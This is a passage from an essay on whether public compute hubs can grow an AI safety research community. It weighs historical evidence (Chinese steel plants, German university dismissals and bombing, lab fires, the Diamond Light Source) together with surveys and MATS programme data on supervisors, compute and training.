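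Incoronato and Lattanzio estimate that each lasting job in the 14 areas cost about $25,000, or $37,600 after allowing for the harm that taxes do to the economy. That is within or near the range for similar programmes in other rich countries. The subsidy scheme that replaced the southern programme in 1992, which also covered companies in the north, cost more per job and did little for employment.

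A hub's managers could easily repeat the mistake of counting only southern jobs if they count researchers who merely changed universities as growth. Researchers who move from frontier companies do enlarge the independent community, even though the total number of safety researchers stays the same, so a fair count has to record where people came from.

Displacement through migration should be a smaller problem for a compute hub than for a factory. A researcher in Aberdeen can use Bristol's chips without moving, so a shared machine is closer to the evenly spread programme that Cerrato and Filippucci preferred. But experienced supervisors are scarce wherever the machine is, and a group that expands to use its GPU-hours may have to hire supervisors from another group.

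### Soviet machinery with and without training

The closest industrial parallel to free compute without mentorship comes from China. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large heavy-industry projects known as the 156 Projects. Twenty of them were steel projects, with 304 plants in total. Each plant was supposed to receive the best Soviet machinery and a team of Soviet experts, who would stay about three years. The experts were to teach engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, show supervisors how to plan production and control quality, and train technicians to run the machines.

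Almost all the Soviet machinery and training came late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment before it left the Soviet Union. Soviet experts had to learn to operate furnaces that were new in their own country, then wait for translators who were still learning Chinese. In the meantime, all 304 plants started work with old Chinese equipment. After the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries in July 1960. By then, 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 only machinery, and 115 neither.

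*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows these plants until 2000. Three of them were supposed to be copies of the same Soviet plant. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and the replacement never came. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan arrived, but the experts reached only Baotou before they had to go home. An American economist who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same type of furnace, he saw workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made.

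The comparison is fair only if the delays had nothing to do with how promising a plant was. Giorcelli and Li present good evidence for this. Before the transfers, the three groups of plants had similar output, output trends, productivity and staff. Afterwards the government did not give any group noticeably more materials, loans or experienced officials. Moving machines or experts to better plants would also have been difficult, because each shipment and each translator's vocabulary suited one design.

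| Measure | Effect of machinery alone | Additional effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Steel output after 2 years | No clear gain | +7.9% |
| Steel output after 20 years | No clear gain | +19.1% |
| Steel output after 40 years | No clear gain | +48.7% |
| Productivity after 40 years | No clear gain | +46.4% |
| Output of suppliers and customers | +10.0% | +20.3% |
| Productivity of suppliers and customers | No clear gain | +19.2% |
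| Private firms in the county | No clear gain | +16.6% |

After a slow start, plants that received only machinery produced 12 per cent more steel by the seventh year than plants that received nothing. Their lead then shrank and was gone within twenty years. An evaluator in the seventh year would have judged the machinery a success, and a compute hub without mentors could look equally good in its first few years.

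Training had an immediate benefit. Soviet experts taught a way of sampling molten metal that cut the time needed to check its composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a bad batch while they were still making it. Plants that received training also did more preventive maintenance and lost fewer hours to breakdowns.

The training had its larger benefit after the Soviet equipment became obsolete. The equipment was excellent in the 1950s, but by the late 1960s it had been superseded by continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into long slabs. Although China could buy very little from abroad, plants with trained staff were much more likely to adopt the new furnaces, partly because the experts had encouraged them to set up research laboratories. Plants that had received only machinery were no more likely to adopt them than plants that had received nothing.

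The plants that had received training also trained other people, opening schools for technicians and running courses for engineers, including some from related plants. By the late 1990s, more than thirty years after the original teachers had left, these plants' counties had 13 per cent more science and engineering graduates, relative to population, than counties whose plants had received only machinery. A lasting research community also needs to train others in this way.

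No plant in Giorcelli and Li's study received training without machinery, a gap that matters for the comparison with compute. They can show that the gains from machinery did not last without training, but not what training would have achieved alone. Their results therefore do not suggest that a government should spend a hub's whole budget on teachers. Engineers who had never used a modern furnace might have gained little from three years of lessons about one.

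The gap between trained and untrained people was probably also wider in China than it would be at a hub. In 1957, fewer than 35 per cent of technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond a technical middle school, and for about twenty years after 1960 they had almost no foreign experts to ask. A doctoral student with a failing training run can read the manual, write to someone at another university or ask an AI agent. But the workers at Tangshan had Soviet designs to copy, while a student devising a new experiment has no design to copy. The finding that equipment loses its value without know-how probably applies to compute too, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

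### Why some clusters declined

The counties around the Soviet-built plants fared worse than the best plants did. In *Industrial clusters in the long run*, Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026) compared 98 counties at or near one of these plants with 98 counties that had been about as suitable for one. They relied on the fear of American bombers, which influenced where the plants were built but had nothing to do with later growth.

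After the Korean War, Chinese planners wanted new plants built where fighters from Soviet and North Korean airbases could protect them. When China and the Soviet Union later became hostile, the Soviet bases became a threat, and sites chosen for their protection in 1953 lost that advantage. Heblich and colleagues used each county's exposure to air attack in 1953 to predict whether it got a plant, and adjusted for its exposure in 1964.

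In 1982 output per person in the counties with plants was about 80 per cent higher than it would have been without them. By 2010 it was about 20 per cent lower. The estimate for 2010 is compatible with anything from almost no gap to one of about 30 per cent, but the earlier lead had clearly disappeared. China's southern coast boomed in the same period, which could have distorted the comparison, but the decline remained when Heblich and colleagues left out the coastal provinces.

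Most of the original plants were still doing well in 2010, but they accounted for only about 2 per cent of the value their counties produced, so the weakness was in the other firms. Many of these had specialised in supplying a plant or using its products and had little reason to try anything new. They were less productive and less innovative than similar firms elsewhere. College graduates in these counties were also less likely to run a company, partly because people who wanted to start one moved away to do it.

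This result and the finding that suppliers of trained plants did well can both be true, because the two studies made different comparisons. Giorcelli and Li compared those suppliers with suppliers of plants that had received only machinery, whereas Heblich and colleagues compared firms near any of the plants with firms in counties that had none. A supplier near Baotou could have done better than one near Tangshan and still have fallen behind one in a county with no Soviet plant and a greater variety of businesses.

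In the Italian areas, by contrast, manufacturing became less specialised over time and new kinds of business arrived. Overspecialisation is therefore a plausible explanation for the Chinese decline, although the two countries differed in many other respects. A safety community could also become too specialised. If one hub trains most of the students and teaches them all to study the same few open models with the same software, they may be slow to notice when those methods stop working on newer systems. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a hub could guard against it by supporting groups that disagree about methods.

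American wartime factories had better long-run results. During the Second World War the US government paid for large plants in scattered places outside the main industrial centres, mostly for military reasons. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) compares the counties that got plants with others that had similar populations and looked much the same before the war. Over the next forty years family earnings rose by 5 to 10 per cent in the counties with plants. Men born there in the 18 years before the war earned about $1,200 a year more as adults, and those from the poorest families about $1,800 more.

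Garin and Rothbaum found that education explained little of the gain. Children who were younger when the plant opened, and so grew up with it for longer, did not benefit more. The gain came from better-paid jobs available to them as adults, and it went mainly to those who stayed in their home county. Most of the plants had kept operating and paying workers after the war, either because private companies bought them cheaply or because the government used them for defence production throughout the Cold War.

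Timing may explain part of the difference between the American and Chinese results. The American earnings data run from 1969 to 1984, and the Chinese counties were also far ahead in 1982. Heblich and colleagues point out that the American counties had lost some of their industrial lead by 1990. But those counties stayed permanently larger, and the American results show no collapse like the one in China.

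Even for factories, the American success may be hard to repeat. The wartime plants needed many moderately skilled workers, had strong unions and faced little foreign competition. Garin and Rothbaum re-examined large plants that opened in the late twentieth century and found no similar effect on local wages. A modern supercomputer needs far fewer staff than a wartime aircraft factory, so its direct effect on local jobs should be smaller.

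### What carries over to compute

Much of the effect in Italy and the United States depended on workers who lived near a plant and spent their wages locally. A hub's users can be anywhere, so effects on local wages, shops and house prices, whether positive or negative, are very weak evidence about safety research. The Chinese steel study is more relevant because it compares plants and their staff, so its main result does not depend on a local labour market.

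The American results support the earlier point that people who learn on a hub will need employers. The men who benefited from the wartime plants had well-paid jobs available in the same county for decades. The equivalent for safety researchers is a permanent post at a university, non-profit or public institute, which could be in any town.

Equipment also becomes obsolete much faster at a compute hub than in a factory. A blast furnace can work for decades, and even the Soviet machinery took ten to fifteen years to become obsolete. AI chips fall well behind the newest ones within about five years, roughly the length of a doctorate, so a student who starts on a new machine may finish as its operators are planning to switch it off. Skilled services in Italy took twenty years to start growing, which would cover about four generations of AI hardware.

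This makes the Chinese evidence more worrying for hubs that neglect people, because the advantage of having the machines will end sooner. A government can replace the chips, as Britain and the United States seem likely to do, but new chips are useful only to people who know what to do with them. The steel plants that received training coped with new technology because the staff who understood the old furnaces were still there to choose and run the next ones. A hub that hires its engineers and trainers on contracts tied to a single machine risks losing them when the next machine arrives.

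## What happens to science when equipment or scientists are added or removed

None of the Chinese steel plants received training without machinery, so their records can't show which was worth more. German universities allow a better comparison. Between 1933 and 1945, some of their science departments lost many of their scientists and some lost their buildings, and the departments hit hardest by one loss were often not those hit hardest by the other.

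### German departments that lost people or buildings

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which in Germany included university scientists. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. By 1940 the government had dismissed 15 per cent of the physicists at German and Austrian universities, 14 per cent of the chemists and almost 19 per cent of the mathematicians. Most of those dismissed emigrated. A few years later, Allied bombers destroyed many of the buildings where their former colleagues worked.

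Waldinger (2016), *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals to measure what scientists contribute to a department's research and the bombing to measure what its facilities contribute. For an earlier version with the same title (Waldinger, 2012), he listed the staff of 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and counted their publications in leading journals around each date. To find out how badly bombs had damaged each department, he and his assistants used reports that universities had written to get money and materials for rebuilding.

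Comparing the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities works only if neither depended on how well a department was likely to do. The dismissals depended on ancestry and politics, and their effects varied even within one university. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians and none of its physicists. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and for much of the war aircrews struggled to hit a chosen town. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians and 8 of its 20 physicists, but bombs did not damage its science departments. Münster lost no physicists or chemists to the dismissals, but bombing later destroyed all of their facilities.

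Waldinger measured output in standard deviations, a unit based on how much departments ordinarily differ from one another. When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, about one person in an average department of ten, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and was still lower in 1980. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities lowered a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, and it had recovered by 1961. In some estimates, the bombed departments were slightly ahead in 1970, probably because they had rebuilt with newer equipment.

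Waldinger calculated in 2012 that the dismissals led the affected departments to publish 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980, a loss of about a third of their output. The dismissed scientists wrote only 1,181 such papers themselves, so most of the loss was work that other people would have done in those departments. He calculated that the bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers, or about 6 per cent.

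These figures probably understate the importance of equipment. Governments and universities paid to repair the buildings, and Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required students to do up to 1,000 hours of reconstruction work. So the bombing result shows that departments recover once somebody replaces what they lost, but not that they could have managed without the replacements.

The damage reports were also inexact, which tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. Waldinger corrected for this with a second, separate record of the destruction and found that a 10 per cent loss of facilities lowered output by 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and by 0.11 in 1961. Output had fully recovered by 1970. By these estimates, the damage from losing facilities was more than half as large as the damage from losing people, and it lasted at least fifteen years. Losing people still had the longer effect,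 since the departments that had lost them were behind even in 1980.

Bombing affected chemistry no differently from mathematics, even though chemists need laboratories much more than mathematicians do. The estimates for single subjects are rough, but they suggest that Waldinger measured the general hardship of working in a ruined building at least as much as the loss of equipment.

Waldinger also checked whether losing both scientists and buildings was worse than the two losses added together, which bears on whether compute and researchers are complements. In 1950 it was slightly worse, which he took as a sign of minor complementarity. The production function used earlier for compute implies the opposite. If scientists and laboratories are complements, a department with fewer scientists has less use for its laboratories, so losing them too should do less harm than it otherwise would. The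 extra loss was tiny, had disappeared by 1961, and did not appear when he weighted papers by citations, so it is too weak to support a higher or lower value of s.

### Why the best scientists mattered most

Waldinger ranked scientists by how often others had cited their work before the dismissals. Losing a scientist of any rank lowered a department's long-run output by about 0.2 standard deviations, but losing one from the top 5 per cent lowered it by between 0.7 and 1.6. Part of the reason is that these scientists wrote a great deal. The dismissed physicists were 15 per cent of their profession and had received 64 per cent of the citations to its recent papers. But departments had many chances to replace them over nearly fifty years.

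By 1980, the departments where scientists had been dismissed were back to normal size, but the average quality of their hires fell after 1933 and stayed lower in every later period. The fall was largest where the government had dismissed the most cited scientists. Waldinger's explanation is that good scientists attract other good scientists, so these departments also lost the people who would have recognised and recruited the next generation. For example, the mathematician David Hilbert helped bring the physicist Max Born to Göttingen, and Born then used his influence to get James Franck hired. Both physicists won Nobel prizes, and both lost their posts in 1933.

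Students suffered more directly. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compared mathematics doctoral students whose departments lost professors with those whose departments did not. If the average quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the thesis in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and 16 points more likely to ever be cited. The careers of students who lost highly cited supervisors suffered most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

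Of the mathematicians who took doctorates between 1912 and 1940 and later got a German university post, almost 20 per cent got it at the university that had trained them. A department that lost its best supervisors produced weaker graduates and then hired some of them, which helps to explain why the damage lasted so long.

Established professors depended much less on their local colleagues. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that losing good colleagues did not reduce the output of the professors who stayed. Their output depended on the quality of their coauthors, who could be anywhere. Waldinger concluded that a local department is most important for young researchers who don't yet have a professional network outside it.

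These results suggest that researchers need different things from a compute hub at different career stages. An experienced safety researcher with good co-authors could probably work well from a small department by using the hub's computers remotely. A doctoral student in the same department, with nobody nearby who knows the subject, is in a worse position, and remote access to computers doesn't fix that. Surveys of the field could show whether safety researchers see a shortage of mentors.

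The German evidence also suggests that a small field is vulnerable to losing senior people. If a frontier company hires one of the few senior people who supervise safety students at a university, the university loses that person's papers and may also lose the students and colleagues that person would have attracted. Nobody has measured this for AI safety. The situation also differs from 1933 because a researcher who joins a company can still publish, advise students and recommend people for jobs, while the Nazis drove their victims out of the country or killed them.

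The effect of gaining a star scientist may also differ from the effect of losing one. Waldinger suggests that universities wanting to improve should appoint very good scholars, but his evidence that this works is an anecdote about New York University's hiring in the 1980s and 1990s. A single star who joins a department with no other strengths might attract talented people, or might leave after three years.

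### Which equipment is hard to replace

German chemists in 1950 used simpler apparatus than chemists today, and Waldinger warned that the effects of physical losses might last longer in fields that now depend on expensive machines. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) tested the role of equipment in modern science by studying laboratories that were burned, flooded or otherwise damaged.

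The researchers searched news archives, incident reports and the diary of an animal-rights group that attacked laboratories, and wrote to about 16,000 scientists who might know the details. They found 102 disasters between 1980 and 2012 in Europe, North America and Australia. None killed or injured scientists in a way that would make it hard to separate the effect of losing equipment from the effect of losing people. The researchers then matched the 244 affected laboratory heads with scientists elsewhere who had similar fields, careers and publication records. Before the disasters, the two groups published at almost exactly the same rate.

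Afterwards the affected scientists published 16 per cent less, or about 0.6 fewer papers a year. Weighted by journal standing, their output fell by 18 per cent. It showed no sign of recovery twenty years later. Output did not fall in the same way among departmental colleagues whose own laboratories had escaped damage, so shock or lost reputation is an unlikely explanation.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler examined what each laboratory lost, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the German result. They call equipment generic if a vendor sells it, and specialised if the scientists made it themselves for a particular line of research. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did about $4 million of damage to two laboratories, and one of the scientists most regretted losing a collection of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

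| What the laboratory lost | Average change in output, weighted by journal |
|---|---|
| All affected laboratories | −18% |
| Less than $100,000 of damage | No clear change |
| Generic equipment only | No clear change |
| At least some specialised equipment | −24% |
| At least some specialised equipment, newer laboratory | −33% |
| At least some specialised equipment, older laboratory | −16% |
| Only off-the-shelf equipment, oldest third of laboratories | +63% |

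Scientists who lost only generic equipment had two bad years and then recovered. Insurers often replaced old equipment with new, so some scientists had a much better laboratory after a fire or flood than before, which would explain the surprising result in the last row. That group is small and the estimate is imprecise, but it is consistent with the slight lead that bombed German departments had in 1970.

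Baruffaldi and Gaessler describe the process with a simple equation for how specialised equipment builds up:

dS/dt = i × G

In the model, a scientist builds specialised equipment using generic equipment and a share of their working time. These two inputs multiply, so a scientist who has none of one builds nothing. The scientist does best by building first and publishing later. A disaster in mid-career sends the scientist back to the building stage with older generic equipment and fewer working years left, so output may not return to its old level.

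Most affected scientists kept working on the same topics. Those who lost specialised material were more likely to take up new topics, especially if their laboratories were old. Output partly recovered in that group. Equipment that took years to build can keep a scientist on a subject after better subjects have appeared.

GPU-hours are among the most generic kinds of research equipment. A group that loses access to a public machine can rent similar chips the next day if it has the money, so on this evidence a temporary loss of compute should set established researchers back for only a year or two. The loss may be harder on students. In a preliminary look at other members of the damaged laboratories, Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that everyone recovered, but junior people took longer.

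What a safety group makes with its GPU-hours is closer to the Santa Cruz strains. Its products include collections of test questions, models retrained to have a known flaw, and software for examining what happens inside a model. These take months or years to get right, and no vendor sells them when the research question is new. Unlike fruit flies, they cost almost nothing to copy, so they are safer from fire, and other groups can use them as soon as their makers publish them. A hub that required or paid for such sharing might help the field more than one that spent the same number of GPU-hours on separate projects, although Baruffaldi and Gaessler warn that scientists need some reward for giving up what they have built.

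They also recommend longer-term funding, because researchers will put time into specialised equipment only if they expect to use it for years. A British Gateway grant lasts three months. That may be long enough to run an experiment with tools a group already has, but a group that has to build its tools first would spend most of the grant period building them.

The study cannot show whether people or equipment matter more, because all the scientists in it survived. Whether a laboratory lost specialised or generic equipment was also not random. Laboratories with a lot of home-made equipment may recover more slowly for other reasons, such as working in fields where everything takes longer.

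### A new machine near Oxford

The Diamond Light Source is a closer parallel to a compute hub than fires or bombs are, because it added equipment instead of taking it away. Diamond is a particle accelerator in Oxfordshire that produces very bright X-rays for studying molecules and materials. It cost about £380 million and opened to users in 2007. Access works much as it does at a public compute hub: academic scientists apply for time, a panel of other scientists reviews their proposals, and successful applicants pay nothing as long as they publish.

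The government first planned to put Diamond at Daresbury, near Manchester, beside the country's existing accelerator of this type. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity paying 14 per cent of the cost, preferred a site near Oxford, and the government agreed in March 2000 after a long public quarrel. *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2013; journal version 2017) uses Daresbury to estimate what would have happened near Oxford without the machine.

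They began with the 347 papers published from work at Diamond by the end of 2010. For each, they found the five papers whose reference lists overlapped with it most, which gave about 1,500 related papers by people who had not used the machine. They then mapped the British authors in both groups and compared the years before and after 2007 at different distances from Diamond and Daresbury.

Within 25 kilometres of Diamond, output rose by about 6 standard deviations more than in distant parts of the country, with no similar rise around Daresbury. That number is large partly because most British districts produce hardly any papers of this kind, so a standard deviation is small. The number of related papers that did not use Diamond rose by about 5 standard deviations. Helmers and Overman found no gain beyond 25 kilometres, and no clear effect on patents even nearby.

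Very little of this was displacement. Only 28 scientists in the data moved after Diamond opened, with five moving into the 25-kilometre circle and five moving out. Yet the number of scientists writing such papers near Diamond rose. On a quick reading, this suggests that a big shared machine created a local research community out of new people, as supporters of compute hubs hope.

Almost all the extra scientists used Diamond directly. When Helmers and Overman excluded these users, there was no longer a clear increase in the number of scientists working on related subjects, so the growth in related papers came mainly from existing scientists who published more. The number of institutions did not rise either. Scientists counted as new if they were new to this set of papers, so an Oxford biologist who had worked for years on something else and started using Diamond in 2008 would have counted.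 Such a switch adds to X-ray research but may take the same hours from another field. A similar switch into AI safety would still enlarge the safety community.

Oxford's presence is a bigger obstacle. Diamond's 25-kilometre circle includes one of the world's strongest universities, and the site already had a major laboratory and a leading neutron source. The comparison with Daresbury partly addresses this, because Daresbury was also an established research centre, and a check against a third centre, in Newcastle, gave similar results. But neither comparison can show what Diamond would have done in a place with few scientists. The Italian programme succeeded near provincial capitals but failed near the old border, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect in such a place.

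I also trust the result for related papers less than the result for direct use. Scientists often cite their own earlier work and that of people they know, so a search for papers with similar references is likely to turn up the Diamond users' collaborators and neighbours. Helmers and Overman acknowledge that their method may partly explain why so few related papers appear before 2007. Their data also end less than four years after Diamond opened, which is too early to see whether the cluster lasted.

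A scientist usually has to travel to Diamond with a sample, or send it and accept less control over the experiment. A compute hub's users can log in remotely, so its benefits should spread more widely than 25 kilometres. But if related work grew near Diamond because scientists talked informally in person, that growth will be harder to reproduce with a hub.

Some of Diamond's users told Helmers and Overman that without it they would have gone to similar machines abroad, such as those in France or Switzerland, or would have had to drop their line of research. A safety researcher without public compute faces a similar choice between renting chips, borrowing them from a company and picking a smaller question. The value of free compute hours depends on how many researchers would otherwise pick a smaller question, and nobody has counted them for compute hubs.

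### Supercomputers and university output

Studies of computing itself have no natural experiments such as bombings or runner-up sites, so they have to compare universities that bought supercomputers with universities that didn't. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (2014), by Amy Apon and co-authors, examined whether American departments get more research out of their resources when their university has its own supercomputer. It found that local supercomputers raised efficiency in chemistry, physics and civil engineering, but not in computer science.

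Efficiency here means a department's output as a share of the most it could produce with its inputs, such as staff. The method assumes that the most productive departments reach that maximum and scores the others against them. If the best chemistry department with 30 professors publishes 100 papers and another of the same size publishes 80, the second is 80 per cent efficient on that measure. The researcher can then test whether departments with access to a local supercomputer tend to score higher than those without.

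This is fairer than counting papers, because a large department gets no credit for its size. But it doesn't fully establish how productive the department would have been without a supercomputer. A university buys one partly because it already has chemists who want it, and those chemists may be more productive than average for other reasons. Diamond's evaluators could compare the chosen site with one that had nearly won. Here there is no similar comparison with a university that was about to buy a supercomputer but, through bad luck, did not.

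The result for computer science, which sounds discouraging for AI, is a poor guide to AI research today. When Apon and her co-authors did their work, a typical computer scientist studied algorithms, programming languages or networks and could work on an ordinary desktop computer, while chemists and physicists ran simulations for weeks. Machine learning has since become one of the most compute-intensive subjects in any university, and its computing needs are now closer to those of chemistry in 2014. This suggests that the findings for chemistry and physics are a better precedent for safety research that needs many chips.

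Having a local supercomputer may also be a poor measure of access, because computer scientists at universities without one could apply for time on a national machine. If they did, comparing the two groups of universities would show little about the effect of access. Anyone who tries to evaluate AIRR or NAIRR by comparing universities will face the same problem.

A much more favourable estimate puts the return on ARCHER2, Britain's national academic supercomputer in Edinburgh, at £8 for every £1 spent. A ratio like this depends almost entirely on how much of the benefit would have arisen without the machine. If the £8 covers everything of value that users did with ARCHER2, and half of them could have done the same work on a university cluster or a foreign machine, the true return is £4, less whatever those alternatives would have cost. The machine breaks even if at least an eighth of the benefit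 depended on it. ARCHER2 may well meet this low threshold, because scientists who simulate the climate or new materials can't do that work on a desktop computer.

ARCHER2 was built mostly from CPUs, for users in subjects that had relied on national supercomputers for decades. These users already had working code, supervisors who had used earlier machines, and students who could learn from both. New safety groups that receive GPU-hours from a hub may have none of these. A high financial return could also come entirely from drug design or engineering rather than safety research.

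## What AI safety researchers say they lack, and what training programmes show

None of the evidence so far comes from AI safety researchers themselves. They might be short of chips, money, supervisors or access to AI companies' best models, and a compute hub provides only chips. A survey could show which of these they lack, but the most detailed one dates from 2022 and covered AI researchers of every kind.

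### What AI researchers said in 2022

In June 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked American AI researchers what limited their work, and in 2023 it published the results as *The Main Resource is the Human*. According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), CSET listed about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and about 3,900 with technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of the people who finished the survey worked at universities.

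Ninety per cent of respondents called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. That doesn't prove talent was scarcer, since a resource can be essential and still easy to get. A question about what respondents would buy first if their project's budget doubled came closer to measuring scarcity. About 52 per cent would have hired researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would have bought compute. But 82 per cent of the academics used machines on their own premises, often already paid for, so some had little reason to spend more on compute.

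Too little compute seems to have changed respondents' projects more often than it stopped them. Over the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and about 43 per cent had never turned down a project because of compute. But 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and for revisions a shortage of compute mattered about as much as a shortage of researchers.

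CSET also found that most academics did not see compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. This counts against the NAIRR Task Force's argument that scarce computing was drawing leading academics into companies. But the heaviest compute users were more likely to see it as a reason to leave, and they may well include the academics the Task Force had in mind.

Fewer than 2 in 100 of the people on the list replied. A bigger problem is that everyone on it had already published AI research or found an AI job, so the survey missed anyone who gave up because they couldn't afford chips. Those who stay in the field also choose questions they can study with the computers they have. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues about "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Such a researcher reports no shortage, but might do quite different work with free access to a supercomputer.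 The replies are good evidence about what held up the projects people had chosen, but not about how many new people or projects free compute would bring in.

### What safety organisations have said since

The survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it did not report results for safety researchers separately. More recent evidence about them comes mostly from MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London that trains AI safety researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and government.

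They described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people well, so an organisation with money for ten more juniors may be unable to use it. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, which leaves juniors with few places to learn. AI tools seem to be making this worse. Juniors often accept badly designed generated code that experienced engineers would notice. Organisations also expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

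MATS presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it raises money to train people. Prolific, which published *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, has a similar interest because it sells human feedback. The most common answer in its survey, given by 30 per cent of practitioners, was that the limits of human feedback were their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Only 15 per cent named compute and other resources.

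MATS fellows' spending on compute is probably better evidence of what researchers need than what anyone says. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that each fellow could request up to $12,000 for compute and that most used far less. At $3 per GPU-hour, $12,000 would buy 4,000 GPU-hours, less than half of a full British Gateway grant. But fellows and their mentors pick projects that fit the budget and the time available. Their spending shows that people can do a lot of safety research with modest compute once somebody pays for it. A student with no compute budget may be in a very different position.

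These sources cover different people and different questions, so they cannot establish a trend since 2022. Compute is not the top need in any of them, but the amounts offered for it are rising. For its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered $8,000 a month for compute, or about $18,000 in total. That total was 50% more than it had offered for the twelve-week summer programme that year. Some of the increase may be spent on AI agents.

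### How many safety researchers there are

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. These totals come from a list of about 120 organisations. The compiler estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and publications, and gave no formal margin of error. Later versions of the list have raised the figures for past years, partly because the compiler added organisations that had existed for some time. If the 2025 figure is too low by as much as earlier ones were, the true number of technical researchers could be 900 to 1,200.

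The 600 include safety teams at the frontier companies. The list includes 30 people at Google DeepMind, which is probably too few, and company staff who work on safety only some of the time are hard to classify. Excluding company staff leaves several hundred technical researchers, though a more precise figure would be a guess.

This group is tiny relative to the capacity of a national supercomputer. If Britain gave 10,000 GPU-hours to each of 600 technical researchers, including those at companies and in other countries, they would use about half of Isambard-AI's capacity over three months. A government could meet most of the field's ordinary needs with a small share of one machine. Using the rest would require more researchers or much bigger experiments.

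More people want to join the field than it takes in. The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21 per cent a year. Applications to MATS rose by 52 per cent, from 1,454 for summer 2025 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Applications fell between some earlier cohorts, so this may not be a steady trend. If the main shortage is of supervisors, a hub that attracts more beginners would mainly increase the number of people waiting for a place.

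### From application to first job

MATS takes people who can already do some research and gives each a mentor, a project and a few months to work on it. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants through selection.

| Stage of selection | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
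| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For experimental research, which attracted the most applicants, the score was:

Score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

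MATS multiplied each applicant's research score by 1 if their experience directly matched the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was distant. An excellent physicist with no experience near AI safety could lose 40 per cent of her research score. Mentors reviewed the applicants with the highest total scores, sometimes after an interview or a trial task, and ranked the ones they wanted.

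MATS's twelve-week summer programme offered each fellow a mentor, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend, housing and an office. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and various non-profits. Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, counted 115 people who had applied to be mentors in summer 2025. So senior researchers seem willing to supervise someone for three months. The shortage may be of senior researchers willing to take on a junior employee for several years, which is a much larger commitment.

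Three months is often too short to finish a research project. Fellows who stayed on in 2024 told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum during the main programme and were far from publishable results. About three-quarters of fellows now continue into an extension, which according to MATS's *Summer 2026* provides another six to twelve months of funding and mentorship. A Gateway grant also lasts three months but has no built-in extension.

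Employers told MATS that they put more trust in a recommendation from a safety researcher they know than in interviews, qualifications or even publications, and a mentor can provide such a recommendation. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit thus came from helping employers recognise able people. A hub could offer some of this help if its staff worked closely with users, but a grant of GPU-hours alone would not provide a reference.

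Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80 per cent of MATS's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, including grant-funded independent research. An earlier MATS recruitment notice gave the same percentage only for people who had finished before 2025, so it may not hold for the newest alumni. About 10 per cent of alumni have helped to found a safety organisation or research team. MATS counts more than 30 of these, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Founders are important to a lasting community because they create jobs for other people.

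### How much of this is training

A programme that picks strong applicants would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. When MATS was accepting about 15 per cent of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

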